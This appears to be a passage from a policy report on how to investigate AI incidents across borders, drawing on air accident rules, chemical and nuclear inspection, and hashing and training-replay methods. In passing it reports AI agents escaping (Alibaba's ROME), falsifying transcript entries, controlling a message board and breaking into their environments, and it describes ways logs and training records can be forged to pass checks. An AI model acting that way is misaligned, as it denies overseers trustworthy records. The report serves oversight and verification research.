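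Annex 13 gave Ukraine and the United States a formal role in these investigations, and specialists read the recorders in both cases. It could not force Iran to open its military records or China to explain the crash. Earlier editions applied to the two accidents, but the current one has the same gaps. A final report is due within twelve months only "if possible" (6.5), and otherwise the investigating government must publish an interim statement on each anniversary (6.6). If it publishes neither within a reasonable time, the other participants can ask its permission to release a statement on safety issues (6.6.1). They may release the statement if they get no reply within 30 days, but not if the government refuses.

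A similar 30-day procedure lets another country investigate if the state of occurrence has failed to open an investigation (5.1.3), but it does not give that country a right to enter the site or examine the wreckage. No country could have used the procedure against Iran, which did open an investigation.

Only 48% of accidents since 2018 have a published final report, according to figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, cited in CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that cases involving suspected hostile acts, intelligence or defence are more likely than others to end without a full public report. Many serious AI incidents would be sensitive for the same reasons.

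In March 2026, ICAO's council adopted changes on conflicts of interest that take effect in November 2028. ICAO (2026) says they will ensure that such conflicts do not halt or compromise investigations. That seems optimistic, because the changes only describe measures that governments "may take", such as delegating the investigation or inviting outside observers, and a government in Iran's position could presumably decline them. The amendment also requires immediate, unrestricted access to evidence, according to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*, but provision 5.4.3 already requires almost the same thing.

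### Who would investigate an AI incident

Suppose an Irish company runs an American model as an agent on servers in Ireland, and the agent disables a hospital network in Kenya. The roles in Annex 13 would fit roughly as follows:

| Role | Basis in aviation | Closest match for AI | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Where the accident happens | Where the harm happens | Kenya |
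| State of design | Home of the organisation responsible for the design | Home of the model's developer | United States |
| State of manufacture | Home of the organisation responsible for final assembly | Home of the company that connected the model to its instructions and tools | Ireland |
| State of the operator | Operator's principal place of business | Home of the company running the agent | Ireland |
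| State of registry | Where the aircraft is registered | None, since no international register of models exists | Nobody |

The role of the state of occurrence is hard to apply to AI incidents. In aviation, that state leads the investigation and guards the evidence, which works because the wreckage is usually on its territory. Kenya would have only the hospital's own computers to guard, because the agent's logs would be in Ireland and the training records in the United States. Annex 13 requires every country to give the investigating country the relevant information "available to it" (5.14), but a private company's transcripts may not be available to its government. The health regulations have the same weakness, because they also limit the duty to share information to what is "available".

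If the drafters instead treated Ireland as the state of occurrence because the agent ran there, Kenya could lose most of its rights. Its expert could visit the server room and read the published report only if Kenyans had died or been seriously injured. An attack that wiped a Kenyan bank's records would not qualify. A better rule would let Kenya lead the investigation and require every country with evidence on its territory to preserve it from the moment it learns of the incident.

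Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has also covered certified remotely piloted aircraft. Investigators may examine material that includes the pilot's station and its data link to the aircraft (note to 5.6). The station may be in a different country from the wreckage.

An AI agent could also cause harm in twenty countries within an hour, and each would be a state of occurrence. For accidents over the high seas, Annex 13 falls back on the country of registry to investigate (5.3). The nearest equivalent for AI would be the developer's home country, which may want to protect its own industry. This is one reason some proposals would give the investigation to an international body.

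The rule on manufacturers' advisers would transfer to AI more easily. Boeing's engineers can join an investigation because they know the aircraft, but they work under a government representative's supervision (5.24.1). In the August 2026 inquiry at OpenAI, the company set the scope and selected most of the evidence. Under the aviation system, OpenAI's engineers would still have explained the systems and searched for transcripts, but the investigator in charge would have decided what to examine.

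### How far the comparison with flight recorders holds

Flight recorders exist to help investigators, and a suitably equipped laboratory in another country can read them. AI developers keep transcripts mainly for their own engineers, in whatever form suits them. The transcripts OpenAI supplied lacked the times of individual actions, and dozens contained falsified entries. Before countries can exchange AI evidence as they exchange recorder data, they need to agree what a transcript must contain and how to protect it from tampering by the agent.

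Aviation investigators also have radar and radio recordings from the ground. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without waiting for a report, whereas AI regulators depend on what companies choose to report. He cites the escape of Alibaba's ROME agent, which a cloud firewall detected. The developers first took it for an ordinary security incident and traced it to their own agent only when they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. Firewall logs may be the closest thing AI has to a radar recording, but they are less independent if the developer also owns the cloud.

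The rules on protected records would need to change too. Aviation rules protect cockpit conversations so that people will keep talking to investigators. That reason doesn't apply to an AI agent's transcript, although any customer data in it should be kept confidential. A similar rule for AI should protect what a developer's employees tell investigators and treat the transcript more like flight data.

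Aircraft manufacturers have a commercial interest in shared safety, because a crash can frighten passengers away from every aircraft of the same type and an investigation can clear the manufacturer. The consultant quoted by the Associated Press, for example, saw no sign of an aircraft fault in the data from flight 5735. AI developers have less to gain, because their model will usually be the main suspected cause and rivals will learn from its failures. They still have some interest in pooling what they learn. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has published a proposal for an exchange where companies would share findings about AI incidents. In the CircleID article, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, welcomes the idea but objects that governments would be only "non-controlling observers". He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons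 to be public.

The comparison is weakest for the weights. A competitor could study every reading from flight 5735 without learning how to build a Boeing 737, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. Transcripts fall between the two, because they do not contain the model but may reveal working attack methods, and a rival could train its own system on the reasoning text. Countries could therefore send selected transcripts to a foreign laboratory under strict conditions, much as they send flight recorders. The weights would have to stay where they are, so foreign investigators would have to travel to them.

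## Chemical and nuclear inspection: split samples, managed access and sealed recordings

If a model's weights have to stay with the developer, foreign investigators must work inside a building full of unrelated secrets, escorted by a host that may have something to hide. Chemical weapons inspectors have detailed rules for this kind of situation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans the weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply, mostly through routine visits to sites that governments have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any facility on that country's territory, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains.

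### From notice to entry

The timetable comes from the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. "Arrival" here means when the team reaches an agreed point of entry, such as an airport.

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect |
| Within 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
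| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary the accuser has drawn, or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the team to the boundary, and the team starts watching the exits |
| Within 108 hours | The host lets the team inside |
| Up to 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

A host that uses every deadline therefore has at least five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. It can't use the time to shrink the site, because any boundary it proposes must enclose the whole area the accuser asked for. While the two sides argue, inspectors may take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside.

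Five days is tolerable for chemicals, since a production line is hard to dismantle and nerve agents leave traces in soil and paint. But it would be far too long for AI logs, because a developer could delete a thousand transcripts in seconds. An AI agreement could still give the host five days to prepare for visitors if the duty to preserve evidence began as soon as the notice arrived. The convention leaves a gap here, since a day or more can pass between the notice and the first record of who is leaving the site.

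Exit monitoring would work poorly for AI. Chemical inspectors log, photograph and film traffic leaving the site, and they may inspect departing vehicles, but not people on foot or their private cars. Those rules work for drums of chemicals, but the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier trillion-parameter example would fit on a drive in a coat pocket, and a network link running at 100 gigabits per second could send them abroad in under three minutes. The closest equivalent would be a record of outgoing network traffic and of every deletion, kept where the developer's staff cannot edit it. The boundary would have to be a list of accounts, storage systems and machines rather than a line on a map, since one company's logs may be in data centres in several countries.

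### Managed access

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that let inspectors answer their question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches, but it may take steps to protect national security, and the convention lists measures it may use. The AI counterparts in the table are suggestions and do not appear in any treaty.

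| Measure in the convention | Counterpart for transcripts and logs | Counterpart for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Taking out unrelated customers' data, and listing what is gone | Keeping other models off the test machine |
| Covering equipment | Hiding passwords and personal details | Letting inspectors question the model without seeing the weights |
| Logging off computers | None, because the evidence is on them | None |
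| Testing samples only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products | A search that reports whether a given address or command appears | A test that reports whether the model takes a specified action |
| Letting inspectors choose some rooms at random | Letting them choose transcripts from a numbered list | Letting them choose which checkpoints to test |
| Admitting a single inspector to the most sensitive areas | One person reads the most sensitive transcripts for the team | One person watches the model being loaded |

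Two further rules keep hosts from using this list to avoid showing anything. A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion in some other way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway. The inspectors' report must also assess how much access they had and whether it was enough, so although a host can still refuse, its refusal is recorded.

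Random selection is probably the most useful of these measures for AI. Suppose a developer has removed or doctored 5% of the transcripts on a list. Inspectors who check only 60 entries, chosen at random, have about a 95% chance of checking at least one of those. The developer has to commit to the list before it learns which entries the inspectors will choose. It can still defeat the method by leaving the worst runs off the list, so inspectors would also need to compare the list with a separate record, as the Hugging Face investigators did with the message board.

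Covering sensitive equipment works in a chemical plant because the secret and the evidence are usually different objects. A covered radar set, for example, has nothing to do with nerve gas. An agent's reasoning text can contain both, since it shows why the agent attacked someone and how its developer trained it to reason. Hiding that text to protect the trade secret would also hide the best evidence of motive. For transcripts, limiting who may read them and what readers may take away is therefore likely to work better than hiding the text.

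Chemical inspectors also may not operate the plant. Under the general inspection rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, they ask the host's staff to carry out an operation and watch. Host staff also take the photographs, the inspectors check that each shows what they wanted, and both sides keep a copy. The same arrangement would suit tests of a sealed model. The developer's engineers would type the commands while the investigators watched, and each side would keep an identical record of the questions and answers. The newspapers suing OpenAI lacked such a record when engineers erased their experts' results from a machine.

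### Split samples and control samples

The host's staff take the chemical samples, at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The host may keep a portion of each sample or take a duplicate, so it can run its own test if it disputes the result. Inspectors analyse samples on site where possible. If they send samples off site, at least two approved laboratories must test them, and the OPCW must account for every portion and take back any leftovers. Laboratories must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests to stay approved, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

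The OPCW also includes control samples, whose contents it already knows, to check that a laboratory finds what is there and nothing else. These caused a diplomatic row in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted what he said was a confidential finding by a Swiss laboratory that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent once made in the West. The head of the OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample and had nothing to do with Salisbury. The laboratory had passed its test, but the leak of part of its findings made the result look like evidence of a cover-up. This suggests that anyone using control samples should say so publicly beforehand.

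Most of this would carry over to transcripts. Copies cost almost nothing and don't decay, so the developer, the victim's country and two laboratories could each have a full set. Control samples would be especially valuable if AI models read the transcripts. An inquiry could mix in 50 transcripts it had doctored, without telling the analysts which ones. If a laboratory's model caught only 30 of them, nobody should rely on its finding that the other transcripts were clean. Planted examples would probably have shown the Hugging Face investigators sooner that their search for deception was missing falsified tool calls.

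Inspectors can share a soil sample and give little away, because a gram can show that a factory made nerve agent without revealing how to run the factory. Model weights are harder to share safely, because a full copy gives away the whole model, and half a copy will not run but may still reveal parts of the design. Two laboratories could instead repeat the test on the same sealed model, each sending its own questions and taking home the answers. The number of answers would need a limit, because a rival with enough of them could train an imitation.

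### The Confidentiality Annex

The convention also limits what information inspectors may collect and controls what happens to it after they leave. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record things they come across by accident. Any information is confidential if the country it came from says so. The OPCW gives confidential information only to staff who need it and, where possible, stores it in a form that does not identify the facility. Papers that inspectors need only at one plant can stay locked up there. When deciding how confidential a document is, the OPCW (2008) considers how much damage its release could do and how much advantage it could give someone else.

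Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a country gets at least 30 days' notice before anyone receives clearance to see its confidential information. If a country alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate promptly and, in serious cases, may lift the offender's legal immunity. But the organisation is not liable for a breach by its staff.

The rule about papers locked up at the plant is a good model for weights and the most sensitive transcripts, because investigators could return to them without anyone shipping them abroad. The rule on liability would be much harder for an AI company to accept. A leaked floor plan would embarrass a chemical company, but leaked weights could wipe out an investment of billions of dollars, and the AI company would have no claim against the body whose inspector lost them. Governments would have to decide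 in advance who pays for such a loss. Secrecy agreements are also weaker in a small industry, where an inspector's next employer may well be a competitor and the inspector will still remember which training method worked.

### Why nobody has used a challenge inspection

No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect, and none has been reported since. The OPCW has rehearsed the procedure in exercises, but nobody knows how the carefully drafted timetable and managed access rules would work against a host that was really hiding something.

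One reason is that members have had gentler options. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of cases where countries fell short of their duties, with responses ranging from informal clarifications to technical assistance. In the Salisbury case, Britain invited the OPCW to help on British territory and did not demand entry to a Russian site.

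The other reasons are political and harder to document. A request could easily leave the accuser worse off. It has to set out the information behind the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The accused country has days to clean up, and if inspectors then find nothing, it can claim to have been cleared. It may also respond with a request of its own.

An AI agreement that let governments demand entry to each other's laboratories on suspicion would probably have the same result. Air accident investigations avoid the problem because a crash triggers them, so nobody has to make an accusation. Inspection after an AI incident could likewise start with an event that fits a definition agreed beforehand, and no government would have to use political capital to begin it.

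### Iran's recordings

The closest precedent for a sealed AI log comes from nuclear inspection. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in return for relief from sanctions. The monitoring included cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to breach the limits a year later, and in December 2020 its parliament passed a law to end the extra monitoring unless sanctions were lifted.

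Two days before the cut-off, on 21 February 2021, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, agreed a stopgap in Tehran that let necessary monitoring continue for up to three months. Cameras and instruments kept recording, but the data stayed in Iran and the agency could not look at it. The agency describes the arrangement in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with the same title.

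Iran would give the agency the data if sanctions ended within three months. Otherwise, in the words SpaceWar quotes, "the information will be deleted forever". *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* (Davenport, 2021) traces the sanctions condition to a separate statement by Iran's atomic energy organisation. The joint statement published by the two sides does not include it, and the technical annex remained secret. Only Iran's public account of the arrangement therefore covered the most important question, which was when the agency would get the recordings.

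The sanctions stayed, but Iran did not carry out the threat. It let the agency service the equipment every three months, and the IAEA's report of 9 June 2022 describes the data as still stored under seal. The data was already incomplete by then, because in June 2021 an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, had destroyed one of four cameras at a workshop in Karaj. Iran showed the agency the remains, but not the device that held the footage. That December, Grossi said he doubted the device was really missing, according to Business Recorder. New cameras were installed the same month, but the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

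On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the agency to remove the extra equipment. Over the next three days inspectors took out 27 cameras and two instruments, one that measured enrichment and one that measured the flow of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. They left the equipment and recordings at the same sites under agency seals. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that about 40 other cameras, which Iran had to accept under a separate, older agreement, stayed on. The agency thought it might still be able to reconstruct the record if its equipment was running again within three to four weeks, but the equipment was not running by then. Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data* reports that an Iranian envoy said there would be no access to the recordings unless the 2015 deal was fully restored.

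### What the agency can no longer reconstruct

Inspectors call an unbroken record of what exists and where it is "continuity of knowledge". A gap in that record leaves the current stock uncertain, because the number of centrifuge parts Iran has today equals the number it had in February 2021, plus everything made since, minus everything used up. Even if the sealed recordings proved that the workshops had made exactly 1,000 rotors by June 2022, the total made could be any number above that if nobody was counting for the following eleven months.

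The IAEA reported in September 2022 that "considerable challenges" would remain even if Iran supplied all its records and the sealed data proved complete and accurate. In May 2023 it reported that it could not restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, its heavy water or its uranium ore concentrate. The agency would have to establish a new baseline, and it could not rule out that Iran had in the meantime made far more than inspectors had seen. New cameras were installed in workshops at Esfahan that month, but they could not fill the earlier gap in monitoring.

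The agency could track Iran's enriched uranium for longer, because inspectors still visited the enrichment plants under the older agreement. That ended when Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's September 2025 report estimates that on the day the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency has not been able to verify any of it since.

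The bombing may also have destroyed the sealed recordings. The strikes hit a building at the Tehran Research Centre and a centrifuge workshop at Esfahan. In 2022 inspectors had sealed cameras and data at the Tehran centre and two workshops in Esfahan. The September 2025 report does not say what became of the cameras and data.

In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", PBS News reports. The agency stopped verification in Iran after a new war began on 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). As of November, the only site it had inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of highly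 enriched uranium within a month, but it had not checked Iran's stock for seventeen months. It also did not know the location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that holding his country responsible for the lost monitoring blames the victim rather than the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). This is a serious point about the uranium, since inspectors were in the plants until days before the strikes. But the strikes do not explain the lost monitoring of centrifuge parts, which the IAEA had already reported as irreversible on 31 May 2025, two weeks before the first bomb fell.

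The stopgap was still better than no recording at all, which was the alternative in February 2021. For more than fifteen months it kept open the chance of a full account if diplomacy succeeded. Its weakness was that access depended on a sanctions dispute the inspectors had no power to settle, so the recordings became a bargaining chip. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, but it cannot make the host hand the container over or protect it from bombing. A second copy in another country would have survived the strikes, though if Iran alone held the key, it could still have refused to open the copy.

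An agreement on AI logs should therefore tie their release to the incident itself, for example by requiring it when a named body finds that an agent attacked a foreign network. If a developer's government could hold back the transcripts until it won a concession on chip exports, investigators could be denied them, as nuclear inspectors were denied Iran's tapes.

A gap in logging damages some AI records more than others. A sealed transcript from 11 July remains good evidence of what an agent did that day, even if logging stopped the next day. A gap does more damage to records of where copies of a model have gone, as it does to a count of centrifuge rotors. If the log of copies is missing a week, even perfect records before and after cannot show that no extra copy exists. Nobody can establish a new baseline by counting, because a stolen copy could be on any large enough machine in the world.

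### UNSCOM and the spies among the inspectors

Hosts have a good historical reason to fear inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The UN had few weapons experts, so UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. It also depended on governments for intelligence, and the United States lent it a spy plane. Iraq persistently lied to UNSCOM and moved files and equipment before its visits. From about 1996, some inspectors responded by carrying radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units hiding the material, with technical help from American, British and Israeli intelligence.

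That eavesdropping helped the commission do its own work, though Iraq had never agreed to it. In January 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had gone further, and US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on inspection teams. In March the Washington Post, citing US government employees and classified documents, reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications for years without the commission's knowledge. Richard Butler, who then led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own ends, including to learn Saddam Hussein's movements.

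There is strong evidence that American intelligence used the inspections as cover, but weaker evidence about how it used the information. Some analysts concluded that the information helped in choosing targets for the four days of American and British bombing in December 1998, which hit security units close to Saddam, but the US government never confirmed this.

UNSCOM's inspectors left just before that bombing and never went back. Espionage was only one cause, since Iraq had obstructed them for years and had already stopped cooperating. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the revelations showed that it had been partly right, which made the commission very hard to defend in the Security Council. In December 1999 the council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors entered Iraq only in November 2002, after nearly four years in which nobody had inspected Iraq's weapons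 sites. UNMOVIC employed its staff directly instead of borrowing them, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence go only from governments to inspectors.

The temptation would be greater with AI, because someone who copied a model's weights would have the entire model, whereas the spies in Iraq obtained conversations. Independent experts would also be harder to find, because most people who can investigate a frontier model work for a developer, used to, or hope to. UNMOVIC's use of permanent staff would help, as would the convention's ban on inspectors from the accusing and accused countries. But most leading developers are in two countries, so that ban could exclude a large share of the people who know how these systems work.

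The Washington Post's account also shows that equipment can be a greater risk than people, because the listening devices were hidden in a monitoring system that Iraq had to accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this risk. The OPCW keeps custody of its inspectors' equipment, the member states approve the list of permitted equipment, and the host may check each item at the point of entry and exclude anything that does not match. For an AI inspection, the equipment would mostly be software, which both sides could examine beforehand and run on a machine that never leaves the building. Checking it would take far longer than checking a gas analyser. If it included an AI model to read the transcripts, neither side could yet tell from the model's weights whether someone had trained it to do anything else.

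## Technical ways to prove records are unaltered and to test a sealed model

A short number calculated from a computer file's contents can show whether the file has been altered, much as the seals that nuclear inspectors put on Iran's cameras show whether anyone has opened the housing. Other methods let outsiders check parts of a training run without repeating all of it, or test a model without seeing its weights. Some of these methods are decades old and run on any laptop, while others exist only as designs. All of them still require trust in a person, a company or a chip.

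### A hash tree for a running log

A hash function turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of fixed length, usually 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A developer makes a hash commitment by giving the fingerprint to someone else to hold. When the developer later hands over the file, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one held.

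The fingerprint normally reveals nothing about the contents, but if an entry is short and predictable, such as "approved" or "refused", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matches. Developers can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

A log keeps growing, and a hash tree lets an investigator check one entry without seeing the rest. Suppose an agent's log has four entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to two characters; real ones usually have 64.

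| Log entry | Hash of the entry | Hash of the pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent lists the files on a server | 3f | 9d, from 3f and a8 | e6, from 9d and 27 |
| 2. Agent asks for the password file | a8 | 9d, from 3f and a8 | e6, from 9d and 27 |
| 3. Server refuses | 51 | 27, from 51 and c4 | e6, from 9d and 27 |
| 4. Agent tries another user's account | c4 | 27, from 51 and c4 | e6, from 9d and 27 |

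The developer lodges only the root, e6. To prove later that entry 2 was in the log, it discloses that entry and two hashes, 3f and 27, and keeps the other three entries secret. The investigator hashes the entry to get a8, combines it with 3f to get 9d, and combines that with 27 to get e6. If the developer had changed a word of the entry, the calculation would end in a different root.

When the agent adds four more entries, the developer builds a second tree for them and hashes its root together with e6. The developer can then show that the new root contains the old one, so nobody has rewritten the first four entries since. Proofs stay short because doubling the log adds only about one hash to each proof. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to AI agents, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof. The same structure already protects the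 certificates that identify websites.

A root is useful only if someone other than the developer holds it and has recorded when it arrived. Otherwise the developer could rewrite the log, build a new tree and present the new root as the original. Amazon's cloud service provides fingerprints of its customers' activity logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that relying on them means trusting Amazon, which is no use if Amazon is a party to the dispute. If a developer lodges one root a day, an employee or an agent has up to a day to alter new entries unnoticed. In the Hugging Face case, agents may have controlled the message board for about a week before OpenAI copied it. Hourly roots lodged outside OpenAI would have shown whether the agents had edited any older messages.

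### An unaltered record can still be false

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since the developer lodged it, but not that the record was true or complete when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and writes its log. They added a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

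Gaps also occur without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls at once and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, it dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28. The resulting logs look complete. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

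The team solved most of the problem by keeping a separate log of the traffic between harness and model, outside the harness's control, and comparing it with the harness's own log. On one set of runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. AI models that had only the harness's log either missed about half of the alterations or found more but wrongly flagged many genuine records as altered.

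Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no signature or hash on an operator's own log can establish that an agent always obeyed the rules if the operator could omit a forbidden action without changing any independent record. In their invented example, a company's signed log lists three emails from its agent and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. One well-documented violation is enough to disprove a claim of good behaviour, but supporting the claim requires records that would have revealed any violation.

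Hashing would not have exposed the falsified tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts if the agents had falsified them before anyone calculated the hash. A rule on hash commitments therefore also needs to require another system, such as a firewall or a tool server, to keep its own log of the same events.

### How many segments to check

Rerunning a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so investigators have to check a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. Each random check lands on a genuine segment with probability 1 − f, and all k checks do so with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

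1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this comes to about 95%.

| Share of segments that is false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of segments does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well on a million segments as on ten thousand. But the method is weak against small, targeted changes, which may be all someone needs to plant a hidden behaviour or conceal one embarrassing stretch of training. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find it 3% of the time.

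The formula also assumes that the developer committed to every segment before anyone chose the sample, and that a check never misses a false segment. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on small models by fabricating part of the training record. With 10% fabricated and ten segments checked, at most 35% of the forgeries should have passed, but between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model.

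Most of the excess was due to chance in which segments were sampled. However, one forgery passed even though a partly fabricated segment was checked. Of that segment's 50 training steps, 35 were genuine, and the permitted error was large enough to cover the other 15. Nguyen and colleagues also warn against revealing the sampled segments one by one during training, because a developer who has seen the last check can fabricate everything after it without being caught.

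### Replaying parts of a training run

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, turned this kind of sampling into a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. The developer keeps the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. If it saved checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 1,050, an inspector can load the first, train for 50 steps on the listed data and check whether the result matches the second. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already proposed checking sampled training steps against a hash tree. Shavit extended the idea to arms control by proposing chips that would save occasional snapshots of the weights and a system for tracking those chips from factory to data centre.

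A match proves that the listed data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next, but a forger can construct records that pass even if the developer did not train the model this way. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer cannot choose a convenient order afterwards. The second defence relies on the fact that a model briefly performs better on the examples it was just trained on. If a checkpoint does no better than usual on the data listed just before it, the list is probably false. These tests caught all previously published attacks.

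After an incident, however, investigators may most want to know whether the developer trained the model on data missing from the list. Evidence that the model memorized the listed data does little to settle this, because it could also have been trained on other data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that Choi and colleagues' method could not reliably detect added data.

### Cost, rounding errors and forgery

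Liu and Sharma's own method detects added data by recording a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replaying about 1% of the steps. On a model with two billion parameters, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The method caught nearly all data changes large enough to corrupt a model. But a 19% slowdown would add 17 days to a ninety-day run, and a trillion-parameter model is 500 times the size of the one tested. The method also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's machine and that the developer supposedly cannot alter or imitate. That may be secure enough for academic leaderboards, which Liu and Sharma had in mind, but probably not against a government.

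*Verde* (2025) describes how to settle disputes between two parties who ran the same training and got different results. A referee finds the first checkpoint where their results differ. Both parties rerun the training just before it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they have isolated a single step. With 100 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 1.1% of the run. Training a frontier model twice in full would be far too expensive, but a developer and an investigator could each replay one suspicious stage.

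Honest reruns may also fail to match the original results. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in whatever order the numbers become ready, and the rounding differences accumulate.

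Inspectors can allow for some error when they rerun training, but forgers can exploit the allowance. For one type of image model, Nguyen and colleagues had to set tolerances of between 5% and 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment. At 84%, a rerun could miss the recorded result by most of that distance and still pass. The alternative is to make the chips calculate in a fixed order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang found that this slowed a seven-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%. A fixed order is much harder to achieve with one common way of spreading a large model over several chips, because the available settings cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64% to 89%.

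*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could forge a training record by joining segments from different runs. Each segment passes when inspectors replay it, and only the joins are false, so a random sample will probably miss them. Low-compute tests on every segment work better, such as checking that each segment's final weights have the same hash as the next segment's starting weights. In another attack, the declared "training" code copies in finished weights hidden in the data, so inspectors have to examine the code as well as run it. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen such constraints on forgers but acknowledge that they are rules of thumb, which a new attack might evade.

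If all the commitments come from the developer, even a full set may describe a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose attaching an outside device to the cables between machines to fingerprint the traffic during training. The developer would later have to prove that its declared run produces exactly that traffic, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues checks only samples, and they estimate the extra cost to the developer at 2% to 10%.

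Nobody has built the system, and its designers expect a working prototype to take about three years. It would not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. That is a serious gap for incident investigations, since OpenAI found that rewards had sometimes encouraged its models to break into parts of their environment. Fixing the data order in advance is also a weaker defence in reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data as it learns.

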